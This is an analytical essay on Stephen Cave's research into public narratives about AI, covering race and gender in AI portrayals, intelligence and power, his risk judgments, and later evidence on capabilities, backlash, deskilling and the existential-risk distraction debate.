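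The survey gives much less evidence about where these attitudes came from. When 622 people described AI in their own words, 25 per cent mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues thought this association might direct worry towards armed machines and away from biased algorithms. But only 14 people mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues were surprised that people with less education and income were less likely to know the uprising story, since British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator. If such pictures were a main source of the story, one would expect these people to be more likely to know it.

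In the survey, 61.8 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought that nobody could stop the technology, and many felt that companies and politicians would not listen. "Who is going to ask me?" wrote one. The survey took place almost four years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used a system they could talk to, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the concern with control has lasted. In a more recent public dialogue for the UK government, participants suggested clear guidelines for keeping human oversight wherever organisations introduce AI, partly so that people in healthcare and education would not lose important skills. They were asking for control over systems already in use, which are well short of superintelligence.

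### Who builds the machines and what they look like

The eight stories come from the English-speaking West. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, and pointed out that Japanese fiction more often portrays intelligent machines as friends or tools. CFI extended this comparison in its Global AI Narratives project. In slides for the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, Dihal outlined plans for workshops in Japan, Singapore, Africa, South America, South Asia and China. Cave's co-edited volume *Imagining AI* is about how different cultures see intelligent machines.

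Western portrayals of AI also favour men. The Royal Society objected to *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film in which a man is chosen to judge whether a female robot has human-like intelligence mainly because he will find her attractive. A 2023 study by Cave, Dihal and two colleagues found very few women among the AI scientists in popular films.

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that the English-speaking West mostly imagines AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They point to humanoid robots, voice assistants and films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a white actor voices the bodiless computer HAL. When they searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence robot" in April 2020, nearly all the figures were white in colour or ethnicity.

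Experiments have shown that people see race in robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match the skin tones of black and white people, and between 53 and 70 per cent of participants assigned it the corresponding race. In a video game where they had to shoot only armed targets, other participants showed much the same bias against robots coloured to look black as people show against black men.

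Cave and Dihal think AI is often portrayed as white because Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people. Another explanation is that white engineers and film-makers model AI on themselves without thinking about it. Cave and Dihal find this insufficient, because white writers have often given aliens other ethnicities, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian stereotype who rules a planet in *Flash Gordon*. They also suggest that white robot servants let white audiences imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who do much of the domestic work today.

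The experiments don't show why designers made most robots white, and Cave and Dihal describe their methods as qualitative. Their film examples would be more persuasive with a count of how often white actors play comparable human characters. The harms they describe are also possibilities, and one bears directly on the dispute between the two camps. If people picture AI as a white professional, they may worry most about the jobs of lawyers and journalists, although poor and marginalised people are likely to suffer more.

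In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) replied that researchers also need to look at gender and at the many forms whiteness takes in these machines. Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that portrayals can vary without being diverse, because white people and white-looking machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

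In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) also traces the fear of an AI uprising to the long Western habit of using intelligence to justify power over other people. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings. Aristotle defended the existing order by arguing that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature and that men had more reason than women. From the seventeenth century, Europeans used similar arguments to defend their colonies.

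Scientists later tried to measure the supposed differences. The English scientist Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that they should have fewer children. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank races, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis had no basis.

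A culture that has treated the more intelligent as natural masters will easily imagine very intelligent machines as masters too. Cave thinks this also helps explain Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. Their position had long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, so they had the most to lose to something cleverer. People already dominated on those grounds might be less alarmed.

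*Scary Robots* gives this only slight support. The uprising story was known to 48 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women, and to 47 per cent of better-off respondents and 39 per cent of poorer ones. But people can know a story without fearing it, and Cave and colleagues suggest that fewer women knew this one because writers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys.

Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, the fear could still be justified. He reasons similarly about intelligence testing, saying that its racist uses do not discredit the whole science. CSaP also reports him saying in a talk that doomsday views of AI stem only "in part" from how people have understood intelligence. Researchers with long-term concerns mostly ask whether anyone could control a very capable system whose goals differed from people's. Such a system could do enormous damage even if nobody believed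 that intelligence gives a right to rule.

Cave's history weakens the assumption that clever machines would rule simply because clever beings do, but it also supports the fear of losing control of AI. Cave and Dihal note that Europeans used superior weapons and transport to conquer other peoples, then treated that superiority as proof that they deserved to rule. Their superiority did not justify their rule, but it did give them power over others, and the fear of losing control of AI is also about a difference in power.

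## Cave's judgments of AI risk and the evidence since

Less than five months after CFI opened, Armstrong (2017) asked Cave in *AI*, an interview for the British innovation foundation Nesta, what he feared from AI in the short, medium and long term. Cave said he did not lie awake worrying that robots would break down his door and come in with a machine gun, and that if robots ever took over the world, they would do it some other way. He dismissed the film version of the danger but left open whether people might lose control of AI by less dramatic means. Elsewhere in the interview he said that the technology carries risks "long before it acquires any kind of manipulative agency", which suggests he thought it might acquire some.

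Cave considered it "as big a risk" that the public would turn against AI, as many people had turned against genetically modified crops, and so lose enormous benefits. He also worried that people would come to depend on machines and lose their skills. As diagnostic software improves, a family doctor may end up typing into a computer and reading out the answer. Patients might then do without the doctor, and he wondered who would still know any medicine. He imagined a society in which everyone had plenty to live on but no meaningful work, and people escaped into virtual reality or joined movements against the machines.

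Cave sounded more alarmed when ITH opened in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. He told the University of Cambridge that technological change can easily cause "huge instability, from revolution to civil war". He said that the last industrial revolution had fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and that social media had contributed to genocide. He thought the excitement about generative AI was justified, but that people needed to think about worst cases in advance to avoid them. He called regulation "vital" and wanted it to take account of how AI might work in five or ten years, because lawmakers could otherwise end up regulating obsolete technology.

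In the same article, the university warns in its own words that the worst cases "could be existential". In his quoted remarks, Cave says that nuclear energy threatens to obliterate humanity, but he does not say this about AI.

In April 2025 Cave discussed job losses, autonomous weapons, the history of intelligence testing and life extension on the Stewardship Commons podcast *Stephen Cave on making AI work for us, not against us* (2025). Its description presents AI as both an opportunity and a challenge, and does not rank the risks.

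Cave's quoted remarks from 2017 and 2023 differ more in emphasis than in substance. In 2017 he gave more weight to the danger that a frightened public would reject a useful technology, and in 2023 to the danger that societies would be unprepared for it. But in 2017 he had already said that people should imagine how things might go badly wrong and work to prevent it, and had suggested a kind of Hippocratic oath for AI developers. Both times, the dangers he described most fully came from how people would live with the technology or react to it. The occasions also differed, since in 2017 he was partly reporting what technology companies had told him about their fear of a backlash, while in 2023 he was introducing an institute meant to prevent disasters.

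None of these statements gives a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI. Cave came closest to a date in 2017, when he called the automation of trucking "conceivable within 10 years". He mentioned speculation that this could eliminate 50 million American jobs, about a third of the country's total at the time. Calling two risks equally big does not specify the size of either, so nobody can score his judgments as forecasts. One can only check whether the things he worried about have begun to happen.

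### When human-like AI might arrive

*AI Narratives*, a 2018 report from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was more specific about timing. It lists Cave as one of its seven authors. According to the Royal Society, human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". The sentence ends a passage on climate change, and the report gives no calculation to support it.

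In November 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published much shorter timescales in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year.

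This does not yet prove the 2018 estimate wrong. Only eight years have passed, METR's tasks are largely software work, and "human-like" could include having a body or understanding other people. But human-like AI now seems unlikely to be centuries away, and a government that relied on having decades would be taking a considerable risk.

The 2018 report based its warning about false fears partly on this estimate. If very capable systems arrive sooner, distance in time is no longer a good reason to call a fear false. Cave's 2023 advice to consider what AI might do within five or ten years has held up better.

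### A backlash over water and electricity

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire repeated in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

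The backlash has differed somewhat from the one Cave described, which was a "gut reaction" to the first great wave of job losses. He imagined a populist American government banning driverless cars. The people who voted against data centres were opposing buildings near their homes, for reasons they might equally have had against a factory. Many people have meanwhile been happy to use the technology, and they can do so while still opposing a data centre nearby. The University of Cambridge noted in 2023 that ChatGPT had gained 100 million active users within sixty days.

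These votes also complicate the idea that a backlash mainly deprives people of benefits. A town that turns down a data centre protects its water supply, and the company may build elsewhere. But if enough towns do the same, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive for everyone. Cave's main hope in 2017 was that AI would help people live with fewer resources, for instance by sharing driverless cars so that 95 per cent of cars became unnecessary. Yet the most successful opposition to the industry is about the resources it uses.

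People may respond more to harms close to them than to distant dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They also write that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. Their work gives some support to Cave's expectation that job losses could provoke a strong reaction, but what people say about a message is weak evidence of how they would behave after losing a job.

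### Lost skills

People worried about dependence long before the technology existed. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), which the Royal Society mentions, humanity worships the machine that runs everything, until the machine fails.

Some recent evidence comes from medicine, the field Cave used as his example. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards.

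That is a worrying drop, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of it. It also covered only one narrow skill over a few months, whereas Cave feared a society in which no one knows medicine any longer. His other fear, of prosperity without purpose, depends on machines taking over most work.

### Headlines about extinction

In September 2026 AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. The following week, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) responded to such predictions by arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable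 commentators. Ball's article repeats the distraction claim that Crawford made in *The New York Times* ten years earlier.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

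The table shows how reading about existential risk affected people's ratings of immediate harms. A dash means the experiment did not use that measure.

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people, US) | May (3,000 people, US and UK) | June (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

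Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected for this. Only the rise in February clearly survived the correction. If anything, frightening headlines about the future made those readers more worried about the present as well.

Only the fall in May fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. But all the participants in June were American, while half of those in May were British, so the June result cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

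In June, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm could end humanity. They may not have been using the scale to compare the size of the harms.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction cause a large drop in public concern about bias or misinformation, but they don't test the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also give every danger a ten, so they did not have to choose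 between them.

### Money, laws and the companies' own warnings

A foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between present harms and long-term risks, and so does a parliament with time for one AI bill. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that society should address more urgent harms first, particularly because researchers have limited resources. The public's ratings of AI cannot show whether long-term research has taken money from work on present harms. Finding out would require tracing the grants and learning what the funders would otherwise have paid for.

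In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette manufacturers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. This could work on legislators even if the public stayed just as worried about bias. To test it, researchers would need records of lobbying and of how bills changed, like the evidence *Transformer* gathered on the China race.

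Not everyone who works on present harms dismisses long-term risks, however. AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's article, complains about the attention superintelligence receives but says it takes long-term risks seriously.

Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, who study the ethics and regulation of technology at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to the companies' warnings in October 2026. They argue in *AI's existential crisis* (2026) that the public funds and fuels the technology, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of its existential risks. People from both camps could make this demand, because it doesn't depend on whether the warnings are right. If they are, growth looks like a poor return for the danger, and if they are exaggerated, the public still has reason to ask what it is getting for its money.

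### Joint authorship in AI safety and AI ethics

The 2019 comment urged researchers with near-term and long-term concerns to take each other's work seriously. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at how often the two groups write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers that twelve computer science conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Using keyword lists and a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on either safety, which includes loss of control and existential risk, or ethics, which is mainly about present harms. Cave co-wrote one of the surveys they used to draw up the ethics keywords.

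Only 609 of the papers, or 9.5 per cent, contained keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were within one field. By their count, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers.

The overall figure makes the divide look worse than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, so the typical author in this group did not belong purely to either. But the three percentages are consistent only if everyone in the calculation is classed as either a safety researcher or an ethics researcher. There would then be about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields, which puts 83.1 per cent of ties within a field. The calculation therefore seems either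 to omit authors who used both sets of keywords or to assign each of them to one field. If it omits them, it leaves out the people most likely to connect the two fields.

Researchers who stick to one field still co-author within it more often than chance would predict. If they had chosen co-authors at random, only about half of their ties would have stayed within a field. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors between the fields. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random. By this measure, the separation is noticeable but far from complete.

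Their claim that the connections depend on a tiny elite is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled. In most co-authorship networks, a few people have many collaborators, whatever they work on. The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of the papers, but the corresponding results concern 5 per cent of the authors.

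Roytburg and Miller pool the six years, so their figures cannot show whether the fields have moved closer since 2019. The figures also leave out journals, where philosophers such as Cave publish much of their work, and researchers can learn from each other's papers without writing any together. Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share more of their methods. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine what happens inside a model, and ethicists could use these to find the source of a bias. Roytburg and Miller also propose a common test that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly.
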